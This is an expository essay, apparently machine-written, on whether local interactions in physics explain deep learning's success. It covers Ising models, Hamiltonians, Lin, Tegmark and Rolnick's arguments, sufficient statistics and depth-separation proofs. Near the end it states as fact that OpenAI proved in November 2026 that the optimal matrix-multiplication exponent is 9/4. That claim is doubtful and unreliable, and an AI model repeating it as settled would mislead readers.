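# Local interactions in physics as an explanation of why deep learning works

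## The question, and the physics and machine learning it needs

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the formula gives good answers. The method works for images, speech, translation and much else, but researchers have no unified account of why, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. One proposed explanation comes from physics. Physical things directly affect only what is near them, and much of nature is organized in levels, with small parts making up larger wholes. Some physicists and machine-learning theorists hold that images, sound and text inherit this structure, and that layered networks happen to suit it.

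### The puzzle in numbers

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, consider greyscale images of a million pixels, each at one of 256 brightness levels. There are 256^1,000,000 such images, a number with about 2.4 million digits. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would be a list giving the probability that each image shows a cat. The universe has about 10^78 atoms, so nobody could store more than a tiny fraction of that list.

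Working classifiers are tiny by comparison. ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image network with 28.6 million parameters, correctly labels 82.52% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, according to the figures in *MAPS* (2026). Those photographs are smaller than a megapixel, but there are still far too many possible images of that size to list.

The number of training examples needs explaining as well as the number of parameters. If we know only that a function never changes abruptly, we have to predict its value at a new point from nearby examples, and in a space of many dimensions hardly any examples are nearby. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) explains that with P examples in d dimensions, the typical distance between nearest neighbours shrinks only as P^(−1/d), and in general the error falls no faster than that. Halving the error therefore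 takes 2^d times as many examples, which is about a thousand times as many for ten inputs and about 10^30 times as many for a hundred. The number of examples or parameters that a generic function requires grows exponentially with the number of input variables, which is called the curse of dimensionality.

Real networks do far better, so the functions people want from them must be far from generic. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about what makes these functions special and whether physics helps explain it.

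### Layers, training and three kinds of network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

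Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer measures a loss, which is how far the network's answers on the training examples are from the correct ones. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the procedure many thousands of times. This method is called gradient descent. The real aim is generalization, which means low error on inputs not used in training.

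In a fully connected network, every unit of a layer receives input from every unit of the layer below, which requires many parameters. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) counts them for small colour pictures made of 3,072 numbers each. A first layer of only 512 units already has more than 1.57 million parameters. A convolutional layer instead uses filters, which are small sets of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture. Here each filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, and a layer with 64 filters has 1,792 parameters.

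That comparison combines two savings, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists separately. One is local connectivity, where each unit receives input only from a small patch, and the other is weight sharing, where every position uses the same weights. Sixty-four filters at each of 1,024 positions make 65,536 units, which would need about 201 million parameters if fully connected. Restricting each unit to its patch, while letting it keep its own weights, cuts this to about 1.8 million, a factor of 110. Sharing the weights then cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. So the larger reduction in this example comes from weight sharing rather than locality. Weight sharing works because shifting a photograph of a cat by a few pixels doesn't change which object it shows.

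Transformers, which are networks based on attention, have no built-in preference for nearby parts of the input. The input is a sequence of tokens, such as words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the others, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to sum the values. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) gives the example of the word "bank", whose meaning the network can determine by putting weight on "river". The formula does not include distance, and the network gets word order only from position vectors that the designer adds to the input.

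For images, the tokens are small square patches. One such network in the *MAPS* list, ViT-B/16, reaches 81.07% on ImageNet with 86.6 million parameters. ConvNeXt-Tiny does only slightly better, with about a third as many parameters. Anyone who attributes the success of deep learning to local wiring has to explain why ViT-B/16 comes so close.

### What universal approximation leaves out

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that a network with a single hidden layer (one layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a cube as closely as one likes, which seems at first to solve the puzzle. Halverson sketches the reason. A unit with very large weights behaves almost like a step function, the difference of two steps is a bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any curve.

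If ten bumps are enough to approximate a function of one variable, a function of two variables needs about a hundred at the same resolution, and a function of d variables needs about 10^d. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a classical result that a single hidden layer can approximate a function with k derivatives to within error ε using on the order of ε^(−d/k) units. The curse of dimensionality therefore also applies to the number of parameters. No network design can avoid it for functions in general because, as Lin and colleagues point out, there are 2^(2^n) different yes-or-no functions of n bits, so a network for a typical one takes at least 2^n bits to describe. Beyond n = 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the universe.

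The theorem therefore gives no useful limit on network size. It also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right parameters or, as *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) adds, that a network trained on finite data will generalize. Lin and colleagues distinguish expressibility (which functions a network can represent), efficiency (how many units and parameters it needs to represent them), and learnability (how rapidly it can learn good parameters). Their paper is about expressibility and efficiency. In practice, learnability covers both whether training finds a good solution and whether a solution that fits the training examples also works on new ones. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy.

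A target can have some of these properties without the others. One example is the parity function, which is the product of d values that are each +1 or −1. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, note that one hidden layer of d + 1 ReLU units computes it exactly. If the target is instead the product of an unknown subset of the values, linear algebra can identify the subset from a number of examples proportional to d. But Shoshani and Shamir proved that gradient descent with small random perturbations, from a standard random start, makes no meaningful progress unless the number of steps (or some other setting, such as the width) is exponentially large in the number of values multiplied.

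Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and one particular loss, but a function can be highly layered, as parity is, and still be hard to learn. A tree of two-input gates, each combining two adjacent results, can compute parity, and *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses this tree as its example of a target that is efficient to represent but hard to learn. A proof that deep networks can represent a class of functions efficiently therefore does not show that they can learn it.

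### Spins on a lattice, and the Hamiltonian

The standard model of local interaction is a toy magnet. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising published the first analysis in 1925, a history that de Oliveira (2025) tells in *Origins of the Ising model*. Imagine a grid with a spin at every site, a tiny magnet that points either up (+1) or down (−1). The energy of a configuration σ is

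E(σ) = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ − h Σ σᵢ

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring sites only and the second over all sites. J is a positive number, so two neighbours that agree lower the energy. The number h stands for an outside magnetic field. The probability of the configuration is e^(−βE(σ))/Z, where β is the inverse of the temperature (in suitable units) and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

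This formula illustrates the physicists' answer to the puzzle on a small scale. A grid of a thousand by a thousand spins has 2^1,000,000 configurations, and the formula assigns a probability to each using three numbers, J, h and β. Even if every spin and every neighbouring pair had its own strength, about three million numbers would be enough.

Physicists call the energy function the Hamiltonian. The negative logarithm of the probability is βE(σ) + ln Z, which is the energy apart from a choice of units and an added constant. Lin and colleagues use this to extend the term to any kind of data. If p(x|y) is the probability of an image x given its cause y, say "cat", then −ln p(x|y) is the Hamiltonian of cat pictures. A Hamiltonian is local when it is a sum of terms that each involve only a few neighbouring variables.

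Distant spins can be correlated even when the Hamiltonian is local. On a square grid, once the four neighbours of a spin are known, the rest of the grid gives no further information about it. But influence can travel far by passing from neighbour to neighbour. Ising showed that a one-dimensional chain never becomes a magnet, and wrongly guessed that the same was true in higher dimensions. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls proved that the two-dimensional model orders at low temperature. *The Ising model* (Külske, 2025) presents a version in which every spin on the edge of a box is fixed to point up. The spin in the middle is then very unlikely to point down, however large the box. Correlation between distant pixels therefore doesn't refute local dependence, which is a claim only about direct dependence.

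### Four claims that share one word

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from the word "local", which covers four different claims.

| Term | The claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local dynamics | In a physical process, each part directly affects only nearby parts | Heat spreading along a metal bar |
| Local dependence in data | Each observed value depends directly on few others, and those are nearby | A snapshot of an Ising grid |
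| Local target function | One can compute the function to be learned from small neighbourhoods of the input | The number of neighbouring spins that disagree in the snapshot |
| Local connectivity | Each unit of a network receives input only from a small neighbourhood | A 3 by 3 filter |

The argument from physics runs down this table, and every step down needs reasons of its own.

Local dynamics can produce data whose distribution has long-range interactions. In *Phase Separation and Coarsening in One-Dimensional Driven Diffusive Systems*, Evans, Kafri and colleagues (1998) placed particles of three kinds, A, B and C, on a ring and let only adjacent particles swap. An AB pair becomes BA at rate q, and BA becomes AB at rate 1, with the same rule for BC and CA. For equal numbers of each kind, they derived the exact long-run distribution. Its Hamiltonian has terms for unlike particles at every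 separation, with a strength that varies linearly with distance. For any q below 1, a large ring separates into three blocks, each containing one kind of particle.

Noise can do similar damage. *Possible loss and recovery of Gibbsianness* (van Enter, Fernández and colleagues, 2002) considers a cold Ising magnet in zero field whose spins start to flip as they would at a high temperature. In the extreme case, each spin flips independently, like random errors in the pixels of a camera. After enough time, no Hamiltonian whose interactions fade sufficiently with distance describes the resulting distribution of spins.

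Lin and colleagues grant that a simple Hamiltonian usually becomes complicated when we discard some of its variables or observe only some function of them. A camera does both, and because it flattens a scene onto a plane, two adjacent pixels may show a cat's ear and a hill ten kilometres behind it.

The next step, from data to target, fails just as easily. Independent coin flips are as local as data can be, since no value depends on any other. But their parity depends on all of them, and changing any one reverses it. Whether real tasks are more like computing parity or counting disagreeing neighbours is an empirical question.

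A fully connected network can represent a local target function by setting its long-distance weights to zero. The advantage of local connectivity must therefore be that it needs fewer parameters or training examples, or that training would not set those weights to zero on its own. A locally connected network can also represent nonlocal targets if it has enough layers. In a stack of 3 by 3 layers, the region of the input that can affect a unit widens by two pixels per layer, reaching 21 by 21 after ten layers and eventually covering the whole image.

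### Rival explanations and the kinds of evidence

Deep learning may work for reasons other than locality. It may be enough that tasks are compositional, whatever the physical origin of that structure. A task is compositional if its target can be built by feeding the outputs of simple functions of few variables into further such functions. Training may also have a simplicity bias, a tendency towards simple functions among the many that fit the examples. The data may be low-dimensional, with natural photographs varying in far fewer ways than the space of all pixel patterns allows. Or scale may be the main reason, given enough parameters, examples and computing power. These explanations are compatible with one another and with locality. Local interactions could be why so many tasks are compositional, for example, so evidence for another explanation is not automatically evidence against locality.

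Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps of the explanation. Mathematicians have proved what deep networks can represent efficiently and, under stronger assumptions, what they can learn from a feasible number of examples. Other researchers train networks on simulated magnets, or on artificial data with a built-in hierarchy, where they know the structure in advance. Others measure images and text to test for local dependence in real data. Researchers also scramble pixels or remove locality from the network to test how much connectivity matters, and inspect trained networks to see whether locality appears without being built in. Comparing locality with rival explanations, partly through experiments on networks trained on random labels, gives some idea of how much is left for locality to explain.

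## The argument from physics, step by step

The claim that physics helps explain deep learning rests largely on a paper that Lin and colleagues posted in 2016 and published in 2017. The paper contains two arguments that people often treat as one. The first is that a network can work with few parameters because the probability distributions in nature have short formulas. The second is that many layers help because nature produces data in many steps. Spatial locality is a premise only of the first argument.

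### From classification to Hamiltonians

Suppose a network has to decide whether a picture x shows a cat or a dog. The ideal answer is p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the picture. Bayes' theorem expresses this through the opposite probability, p(x|y), which is how likely a cat (or a dog) is to produce exactly this picture:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|y′) p(y′)

Here p(y) is how common the label is before anyone looks at the picture, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Now write H(x|y) for −ln p(x|y), the Hamiltonian in the extended sense, and μ(y) for −ln p(y). The same equation becomes

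p(y|x) = e^(−H(x|y) − μ(y)) / Σ e^(−H(x|y′) − μ(y′))

Machine-learning engineers call this operation a softmax. It exponentiates each number in a list and divides by the total, so the results add up to one. Classifiers commonly end in a softmax layer, so if the earlier layers can compute the Hamiltonian for each label, the last layer turns the results into exactly the right probabilities, with the μ(y) as its biases.

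Magnets make a good test case. Let each picture be a snapshot of an Ising grid in zero field, and let the labels be "cold" and "hot". Under either label the Hamiltonian is −βJS plus a constant, where S is the sum of σᵢσⱼ over neighbouring pairs. The logarithm of the odds on "cold" is then

(β_cold − β_hot) J S + constant

so the network only has to compute S, the number of neighbouring pairs that agree minus the number that disagree. A million spins reduce to one number, and in this case both the data and the target function are local.

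### Why the formulas might be short

A polynomial is a sum of terms such as 3x₁ or 5x₁x₂, and its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, counting repeats. A general polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n+d)!/(n!d!) coefficients. Lin and colleagues observe that the Hamiltonians of physics usually have degree 2 to 4. The Hamiltonian has degree 4 for the standard model of particle physics and degree 2 for Maxwell's equations for light. In *Connections between physics and deep learning*, a talk recorded in August 2016, Tegmark (2017) gives degree 3 for the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids.

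Low-degree polynomials arise in physics for several reasons. When a system strays only a little from a well-understood state, the first few terms of a Taylor series describe it well. Higher-order terms also tend to become negligible if we observe only large-scale quantities. And when many independent influences add up, the central limit theorem leads to a Gaussian distribution, whose negative logarithm is quadratic.

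Even a polynomial of low degree can have too many coefficients to be manageable. For a million pixels, a general polynomial of degree 4 has about 4 × 10^22 coefficients, and even a quadratic has 500 billion. Locality eliminates nearly all of them, because if each pixel interacts only with its neighbours, the number of terms grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Symmetry makes the remaining coefficients the same everywhere.

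Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. The numbers below are for n = 1,000 and a quadratic Hamiltonian.

| Assumptions | Published count | Count with every term |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 501,501 | 501,501 |
| Quadratic, and only adjacent samples interact | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| The same, with identical coefficients at every moment | 3 | 4 |

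The right-hand column includes the constant, a linear term and a square for each sample, and the products of adjacent samples. The published formulas for the last two rows (2n and 3) leave some of these out, but this doesn't affect the argument.

Symmetry reduces the number of parameters more than locality does here, as weight sharing did in the count of convolutional filters. If every pair of samples may interact, but with a strength that depends only on the time between them, the model needs 1,002 parameters, compared with 3,000 for locality without symmetry.

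The example is also too simple for real sound. A quadratic Hamiltonian that couples only adjacent samples, with the same coefficients throughout, describes a signal whose correlations decay exponentially, so it can't represent a hum at a chosen pitch. Coupling samples two steps apart as well adds one parameter and allows a fading tone. A voice needs more than that, so "nearby" has to include more than adjacent samples, although the number of parameters can stay small.

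### Multiplication with four units

A short formula is useful only if a small network can compute it. Addition is easy, since every unit sums its inputs. Lin and colleagues give a construction for multiplication that uses four hidden units.

Take a smooth nonlinear function σ and two inputs u and v. The four units compute σ(u+v), σ(−u−v), σ(u−v) and σ(−u+v). The output unit adds the first two, subtracts the other two, and divides by 4σ″(0), where σ″(0) is the second derivative at zero. (If that happens to be zero, a bias can move the inputs to a point where the second derivative isn't.) Close to zero,

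σ(z) ≈ σ(0) + σ′(0)z + σ″(0)z²/2

The constants cancel because two have a plus sign and two have a minus sign. The linear terms cancel within each pair. The squared terms sum to σ″(0)[(u+v)² − (u−v)²] = 4uvσ″(0), and dividing by 4σ″(0) gives an output of uv.

This ignores the later terms of the series, which matter less as the inputs shrink. The network therefore multiplies u and v by a small number λ at the start and divides the result by λ² at the end. Suppose σ(z) = e^z, an unusual choice that makes the arithmetic easy. Without this scaling, the four units give exactly sinh(u) × sinh(v), which for 2 × 3 is 36.3 instead of 6. With λ = 0.1 the result is 6.13, and with λ = 0.01 it is 6.0013. Each further tenfold cut in λ reduces the error about a hundredfold, and the network needs no extra units.

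This is a much stronger guarantee than universal approximation, where greater accuracy may require an ever larger network. Here the network's size depends only on the polynomial, at slightly more than four units per multiplication. When the inputs are bits, a single unit can compute a product, because the product is 1 only if all the bits are 1, and the unit can check whether their sum equals the number of bits. An Ising grid of a thousand by a thousand spins has just under two million neighbouring pairs, so about two million such units, all with the same weights, are enough to compute its Hamiltonian.

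The proof doesn't cover ReLU, whose graph is straight on both sides of zero. Four ReLU units give |u+v| − |u−v|, and shrinking the inputs only shrinks this output in proportion, so the accuracy never improves.

The construction also does not show that training would find the gate. Shah (2024), in *Survey on "why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, trained one with Adam, a variant of gradient descent, and could not get λ below about 0.10, which is roughly where Lin and colleagues expect the approximation to become reasonably good. A slightly deeper network with 75 parameters learned multiplication well. Lin and colleagues also caution that the weights of a trained network may not look like a low-order polynomial even if the true Hamiltonian is one.

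### Whether pictures inherit the simplicity

The weakest point in the argument that networks need few parameters is its use of "Hamiltonian" for both the energy of a system and the negative logarithm of its probability. Any distribution has such a logarithm, however messy, but it matches the energy only in thermal equilibrium. The pixels of a cat photograph are not in thermal equilibrium with one another, so the standard model's Hamiltonian having degree 4 doesn't imply that −ln p(pixels|cat) has degree 4, or any low degree.

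Lin and colleagues recognize much of this difficulty. Besides warning about discarded variables, they accept that an arbitrary transformation of local variables makes them nonlocal, that this might happen in some image collections, and that one has to judge each application separately.

Hiding a single variable can turn pairwise interactions into higher-order ones. Suppose a central spin interacts with four neighbours that don't interact with one another, so that every term in the Hamiltonian involves two spins. If the central spin is hidden, summing over its two possible values gives a Hamiltonian for the other four in which every pair interacts and a further term multiplies all four together. A photograph of a cat hides a much larger share of the variables, since it leaves out the inside of the cat, its far side and usually the lamp. Shah makes a similar point about farming. Crop growth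 may be easy to predict from soil quality and climate, but predicting it only from how other crops grew in earlier years means learning a much harder function.

Some transformations preserve locality. When physicists group the spins of a magnet into blocks and treat each block as a single variable, the blocks interact almost entirely with neighbouring blocks. So the objection shows that the laws of physics don't guarantee local dependence among pixels, but not that pixels lack it.

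The argument is weaker still for drawings, text and music. Lin and colleagues expect such data to resemble the natural data that inspired them much more than they resemble random functions. That is surely right, but it is a weak requirement. A Hamiltonian for English prose could easily meet it without being local or of low order.

### Undoing a chain of steps

The argument about depth begins with data generated by a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the one before it, possibly with some randomness. Lin and colleagues' main example comes from cosmology. About ten numbers, such as the density of dark matter, determine how strongly the density of the early universe varied at each scale, which takes some 10^4 numbers to describe. Those variations determine the statistics of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from that time (10^8 numbers). Radio noise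 from our galaxy mixes with this radiation, giving maps of the sky at several frequencies (10^9), and the Planck satellite records combinations of these signals, adding its own noise (10^12).

The other example is a toy model of how a picture is generated. A single bit determines whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Its colouring, body shape and posture are then chosen at random. Ray tracing turns these into a flat image, and later steps shift and resize the image and add a background. Each step has a fairly short description, so the whole generative process does too, even though the resulting distribution of pictures is very complicated.

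A classifier has to go the other way, from the pixels back to "cat". Lin and colleagues proved that it can do this one step at a time without losing information. Their theorem uses sufficient statistics. A function T of the data x is a sufficient statistic for y if it keeps all the information in x about y, so that P(y|x) = P(y|T(x)). If we flip a coin a hundred times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias. We could also count the heads in the first fifty flips and the last fifty separately. That pair of counts is sufficient too, but it contains unnecessary detail. A minimal sufficient statistic is a sufficient statistic that we can compute from any other. For the coin it is the total number of heads, and for the hot and cold magnets it is S.

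Call the states of the chain y₀ (the cause) to yₙ (the data), and let Tᵢ be a minimal sufficient statistic of the data for yᵢ. According to the theorem, there is always a function fᵢ such that

Tᵢ = fᵢ(Tᵢ₊₁)

Once we have extracted the information in the data about one level, we can use it to work out what the data imply about the level above, without looking at the data again.

The proof is short. Since yᵢ influences the data only through yᵢ₊₁, anyone who already knows yᵢ₊₁ learns nothing more about yᵢ from the data. This gives

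P(yᵢ|yₙ) = Σ P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁) P(yᵢ₊₁|yₙ)

where the sum runs over the possible values of yᵢ₊₁. The data yₙ appear on the right-hand side only in the last factor, and that factor depends on them only through Tᵢ₊₁, by the definition of a sufficient statistic. So Tᵢ₊₁ is sufficient for yᵢ as well. But Tᵢ is minimal, which means that we can compute it from any sufficient statistic for yᵢ, including Tᵢ₊₁. That computation is fᵢ.

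For example, suppose a factory has two machines that make coins, each with its own typical spread of biases. We flip one coin a hundred times and want to know which machine made it. We first count the heads, then use the count to calculate the odds that each machine made the coin. Longer chains of causes work the same way. We calculate the probability of the original cause by applying a series of functions to the data, one for each step. A network with a few layers per step would have the same structure.

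### Existence is not cheapness

The theorem guarantees that each fᵢ exists, but it doesn't limit how hard fᵢ is to compute or how large Tᵢ is. In general, a minimal sufficient statistic for yᵢ carries the same information as the full list of probabilities P(yᵢ|yₙ), with one entry for every possible yᵢ. That list has two entries if yᵢ is "cat or dog", but 256^1,000,000 if yᵢ is a megapixel image halfway along the chain, which is the same impossibly long list that made classification puzzling. Practical methods need a shorter summary that is nearly sufficient.

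A step that is simple to perform can also be very hard to undo. The AES cipher scrambles a message in ten or more rounds of simple operations, and its designers meant it to be infeasible to reverse without the key. In the talk, Tegmark said that deep learning can perform each inversion efficiently as long as the steps are simple. The paper makes a more careful claim about the forward direction: it is plausible that networks can implement the steps of the generative process efficiently.

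Cosmologists have found efficient and nearly lossless ways to undo every step of the cosmological chain. For a step with n inputs, the number of operations grows as n for the raw satellite data, n^(3/2) for the sky maps, n² for the microwave background and n³ for the density variations. The n³ step has the fewest inputs, 10^4, so it takes about 10^12 operations, ignoring constant factors. The same growth would mean 10^36 operations on the raw data. But people designed these methods using what they knew about each step, whereas a network trained on examples has to find its own.

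The argument also needs separate proofs that flattening a deep network into a shallow one makes it less efficient. If a shallow network could do the same job just as efficiently, the chain of steps would not explain why deep networks do better.

### What would join the two arguments

The theorem about chains does not involve space. It applies to the coin factory, where nothing is near or far from anything else, and it would also apply to a process in which every step mixed all the pixels of an image. Favero likewise treats spatial locality and hierarchical compositionality as separate properties of data, and notes that a model can capture the first without the second.

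Getting from local dynamics to a layered network with local connectivity requires three more premises. Each step of the chain must be local, meaning each part of the new state depends on only a few nearby parts of the old one. Undoing a step must also be local, or at least take little computation. And the chain must have few enough steps for a network with a practical number of layers.

It is difficult to describe how data is generated in steps that are both few and local. In classical physics, the complete state of a system at one moment determines its state at the next, so Lin and colleagues can say that Markov chains technically cover essentially all data of interest, though they concede that this description may be inefficient. For a photograph of a cat, it would be unworkable. Each state would list the position and momentum of every particle in the cat, the room and the camera, and each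 step would last a tiny fraction of a second, so the chain would need far too many steps, even though each would be local. The useful description, from "cat" to posture to pixels, has only a few steps, but they are not local in space, because "cat" has no position in the picture and a change of posture can alter pixels all over it.

The Markov property on its own is also a weak condition. Lin and colleagues note that if a step depends on earlier history, we can include that history in the state, which makes the process a Markov chain again. The argument therefore depends on whether the states are small and the steps are simple.

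A chain ordered by size might meet all the requirements. The outline of an animal would constrain the positions of its head and legs, the head would constrain the eyes and ears, and each part would directly affect only the smaller parts in its own area. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, suggest local interactions between levels as one possible reason why target functions are compositional. They also distinguish three places where a hierarchy can occur. Each input may divide into parts and subparts, the data points may form clusters within clusters, or the target function may have a hierarchy of terms. A dataset can have one of these without the others. For instance, dog breeds form clusters within the cluster of dogs, but we can't infer from this whether a picture of a dog is built from local parts.

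### Is a simple Hamiltonian what a classifier computes?

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), the philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward agree that facts about the world help explain why deep networks succeed, but they doubt that the low order of Hamiltonians is the relevant fact. In their view, an image classifier has to find N-point correlations, which describe how the values at N positions vary together. Two-point correlations can help decide whether two pixels belong to the same object, but Batterman and Woodward think that telling a dog from a cat takes correlations among more than two pixels.

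Batterman and Woodward draw an analogy with materials science. If a block is made of alternating layers, half conductor with a diffusivity of 100 and half insulator with a diffusivity of 1, its effective diffusivity for heat is the ordinary average, 50.5, along the layers and the harmonic average, about 2, across them. The proportions are the same in both directions, so the difference comes entirely from the arrangement. For irregular materials, describing the arrangement well enough can take correlations among many points. Batterman and Woodward think that a label such as "dog" depends on the arrangement of pixels in a similar way.

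*DNNs, Dataset Statistics* (2025) draws two objections from this. If networks compute or approximate N-point correlations, the functions involved are probably complicated, unlike the low-order polynomials of physics. And even if networks did compute simple functions of the kind physicists care about, someone would still have to explain what those functions have to do with recognizing images. The first version, posted in November 2025, called the argument "somewhat compelling" but said that a small space of functions was probably necessary for success but not sufficient. The April 2026 revision replaced that assessment with the two more pointed objections.

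A defender can answer the complaint about complexity by pointing out that simple Hamiltonians can produce very complicated correlations, as the Ising model does near the temperature at which it becomes a magnet. A classifier for hot and cold magnets doesn't need to compute the long-range correlations, because S contains all the relevant information. So two classes of images may differ in their high-order correlations even though the best way to tell them apart is simple.

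The two descriptions are also more closely related than they seem. A term such as x₁x₂x₃ in a polynomial Hamiltonian is a product of values at three points, and its average over many images is a three-point correlation. If we fix the correlations of up to N points and otherwise assume as little as possible about the distribution, the Hamiltonian is a polynomial of degree at most N. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how large N has to be. If Batterman and Woodward are right that pairs of pixels are not enough, then quadratic Hamiltonians are not enough either, and the argument from the central limit theorem fails for images. Hamiltonians of degree 3 or 4 could still be sufficient.

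The argument about depth offers another reply, which is that a composition of simple functions can be complicated. If each of ten layers squares the previous layer's outputs or multiplies pairs of them, the result can have degree 2^10 = 1,024. On this argument, only the individual steps have to be simple, so the complete function from pixels to "dog" can be as complicated as Batterman and Woodward suppose.

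Their complaint about the missing link to image recognition is much harder to answer. The ray-traced cat is an invented example, and the microwave background is a real one whose generative process physicists already knew. Neither shows that the Hamiltonian of cat photographs is local or of low order, or that a network can efficiently undo the steps that produced them. To answer the complaint, a defender would have to find the required structure in actual photographs and show that this structure is what distinguishes cats from dogs.

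## Proofs about what deep networks can represent cheaply

The argument for depth works only if a shallow network of the same size can't represent the same functions. Mathematicians have proved this for several families of functions, and most of the proofs make no assumptions about space.

### Multiplying many numbers

The simplest example is the product of n real numbers. A deep network can compute it with a binary tree of multiplication gates, each made of four units. For 32 numbers, 16 gates multiply the inputs in pairs, 8 gates multiply the results in pairs, and so on through 4, 2 and 1. This takes 31 gates, or 124 units, in five hidden layers. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer needs 2^n units, which is 4,294,967,296 for 32 numbers. They give 160 units for the deep network, but their formula of 4n comes to 128, and the tree has one gate fewer than it has inputs,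 which reduces the total to 124.

A network can approximately multiply n inputs with 2ⁿ hidden units, one for each way of attaching plus and minus signs to the inputs. For three numbers, eight units compute σ(x₁+x₂+x₃), σ(x₁+x₂−x₃) and so on. The output adds those with an even number of minus signs and subtracts the others. When σ is expanded as a power series, a term without x₃, such as x₁x₂, has the same value whichever sign x₃ has, so it cancels between the two units that differ only in that sign. Terms without x₁ or x₂ cancel in the same way. The lowest term left is a multiple of x₁x₂x₃, and shrinking the inputs makes the higher terms negligible.

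The proof that the hidden layer needs at least 2^n units uses derivatives. Differentiating x₁x₂…xₙ by each variable in a subset leaves the product of the remaining variables. There are 2^n subsets, and none of the resulting products is a linear combination of the others. Suppose a hidden layer of m units computes the full product. Differentiating a unit by a variable brings out the unit's weight on that variable, so each subset gives a list of m numbers, one per unit, each the product of that unit's weights on the subset's variables. Lin and colleagues show that if these lists were linearly dependent, some of the remaining products would be too. The 2^n lists must therefore be independent, and since at most m lists of m numbers can be, m is at least 2^n.

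The theorem assumes a smooth σ whose power series has no missing terms up to degree n, which excludes ReLU. It also concerns networks that can reach any accuracy by adjusting their weights, and a fixed accuracy can require a far smaller network. For example, if the 32 inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their product is nearly always tiny, and a network that always outputs zero has a root-mean-square error of about 0.00000002.

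The number of units needed also depends on the type of input. A single unit can multiply any number of bits, and one hidden layer of 33 ReLU units can multiply 32 values that are each +1 or −1. So the exponential number of units is needed because the network must multiply arbitrary real numbers, not because the product has 32 factors.

*The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions* (Rolnick and Tegmark, 2017) extended the theorem by proving the same bound for uniform approximation, where the largest error over a whole range of inputs must be small. It also covered powers and sums of products. Computing x^1000 takes 1,001 units in one hidden layer, but at most 70 in a deep network that works by repeated squaring. For sums of products, the advantage of depth holds only if there are few terms, because most polynomials in many variables need exponentially many units at any depth.

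Rolnick and Tegmark also asked how much each extra layer helps. A network with several hidden layers can multiply its inputs in groups, using 2^b units for a group of b numbers. Applied to 32 numbers, their construction gives these totals:

| Hidden layers | Group size in each layer | Units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | 384 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 4 | 144 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 124 |

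Nearly all the reduction in units comes from the second layer, but more layers become worthwhile when there are more inputs. With two layers, a million numbers would have to be split into groups of about a thousand, and each group would need 2^1000 units. With six layers, the groups have ten numbers and need 1,024 units each. In general, k layers need at most on the order of n^((k−1)/k) × 2^(n^(1/k)) units for n inputs, so the number of layers has to grow only as the logarithm of the number of inputs.

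Rolnick and Tegmark conjectured that no construction does much better, but they proved a matching lower bound only for one hidden layer. They also trained fully connected networks of various shapes to multiply 20 numbers between 0 and 2. The results roughly followed the predicted trade-off between width and depth, even with ReLU activations.

Depth can save connections even in a network with no nonlinearity. One of Lin and colleagues' examples is the fast Fourier transform, which finds the strength of each frequency in a signal. A single layer needs n² connections for this, because every output depends on every input. Splitting the calculation into simple steps reduces the number to about n log n, or roughly 20 million connections instead of a trillion for a million samples. Another example is multiplying an n by n matrix by a fixed matrix of the same size. A single layer needs n³ connections,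 while the best layered method known in 2017 needed about n^2.37. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is 9/4. By that result, a single layer needs about n^(3/4) times as many connections as the best layered network.

These results are evidence that depth is valuable, but not that locality is, because none of them depends on which inputs are neighbours. The tournament gives the same product however we choose the pairs, and some steps of the fast Fourier transform combine samples from opposite halves of the signal.

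### Functions built from small functions

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, deal with a much larger class, the compositional functions. Their standard example has eight inputs:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁,x₂), h₂(x₃,x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅,x₆), h₄(x₇,x₈)))

Each of the seven functions takes two numbers and returns one. Apart from being smooth, they can be anything.

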